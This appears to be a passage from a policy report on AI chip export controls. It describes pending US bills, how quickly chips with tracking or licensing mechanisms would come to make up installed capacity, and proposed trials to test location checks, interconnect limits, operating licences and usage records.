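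The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him that tracking was feasible. Foster has nothing from them in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. The technical evidence supports him on location checks. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* also describes several methods that the government could introduce within about a year.

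By 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to add this bill and two others to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. They had not yet released the final text, and none of the three was law.

| Bill | Main provisions, as Faisal reports them |
|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad |
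| AI OVERWATCH Act | No sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; measures against remote access; 30 days for Congress to block other licences |
| MATCH Act | Tighter controls on chip-making equipment and its servicing |

Senator Jim Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the defence bill in July, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports. The last approval needed was from Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee. Scott first signalled support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

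These bills would do little to oversee training by American companies. The Chip Security Act's requirement covers chips abroad, so a developer with ten sites in the United States would have nothing new to report. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect. Nvidia's reported assurance concerned location tracking, and licensing is much further from being ready.

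### How quickly new chips outnumber old ones

A common objection to all these mechanisms is that nobody can rebuild the chips already in use. This matters less than it might seem, because sales grow so fast. If the computing power sold each year grows 2.5-fold and this year's sales count as 1, last year's were 0.4 and the year before's were 0.16:

all sales so far = 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.4) = 1.67

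share sold in the last two years = (1 + 0.4) / 1.67 = 84%

The calculation assumes that sales have always grown at this rate and will continue to, that nobody retires old chips, and that every new chip, including Huawei's, has the mechanism. Retiring old chips would raise the share with the mechanism, and slower growth would lower it considerably. This is the share of computing power, and the share of chips would be lower because newer ones are faster. Epoch AI's estimate that the world's stock tripled in 2025 implies that two-thirds of it was less than a year old, fairly close to the 60% in the calculation.

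| Time since every new chip got the mechanism | Share of capacity at 2.5-fold growth | Share at 1.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 60% | 33% |
| 2 years | 84% | 56% |
| 4 years | 97% | 80% |

The greater difficulty is the wait for the first suitable chips. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. If chip makers started at the beginning of 2027, the first chips with the mechanism would arrive between mid-2028 and the end of 2030. If the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year from 15.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, there would be about 155 million without the mechanism by mid-2028. A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs 29,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.02% of that stock.

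Controls built into new chips would therefore resolve the objection for frontier runs, which need a large share of recent production, but not for a fixed threshold. Location checks avoid much of the delay because they can run as software on chips such as the H100, if the owner installs it. Owners with something to hide would not install it, so governments would have to treat chips that never respond as suspicious.

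### Trials for each mechanism

Engineers could test an interconnect limit by imposing it on a real cluster and trying to train the best model they can by any method. They should also run ordinary customers' work under the same limit. If low-communication training takes only three times as long but serving a large model becomes impractical, the limit has failed. The 512-replica experiment described earlier would provide much of the evidence on training.

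The Commerce Department could test location checks by placing chips at sites known only to the test's organisers, including some where the chips should not be, and paying a separate team to fake the chips' replies. The organisers would count the misplaced chips that the checks missed and the false alarms. If a million chips were checked monthly, a false alarm rate of one in a thousand would produce 12,000 false alerts a year, probably too many for inspectors to follow up in person.

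A trial of operating licences should give attackers a hundred chips with expired licences and as much time and equipment as a government would have. The cost of unlocking the hundredth chip matters more than the cost of unlocking the first. At $1 million each, unlocking 29,000 chips would cost $29 billion, but if the attackers could turn their first success into a program that anyone can copy, unlocking the rest would cost almost nothing.

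Usage records need two tests. In the first, developers would run jobs of known size in several number formats, at one site and at ten, and the organisers would compare the signed totals with the true ones. In the second, analysts would receive records from many sites and have to identify which sites had trained the same model, while the developers altered their copies to hide the connection.

A flexible guarantee would first have to run on thousands of chips at once to show how much it slows them. Teams of engineers from two rival countries could then each hide a flaw in a copy of the design and in some of the finished chips, and look for the flaws the other team hid. If the teams could not find them, neither government would have good reason to trust the device.
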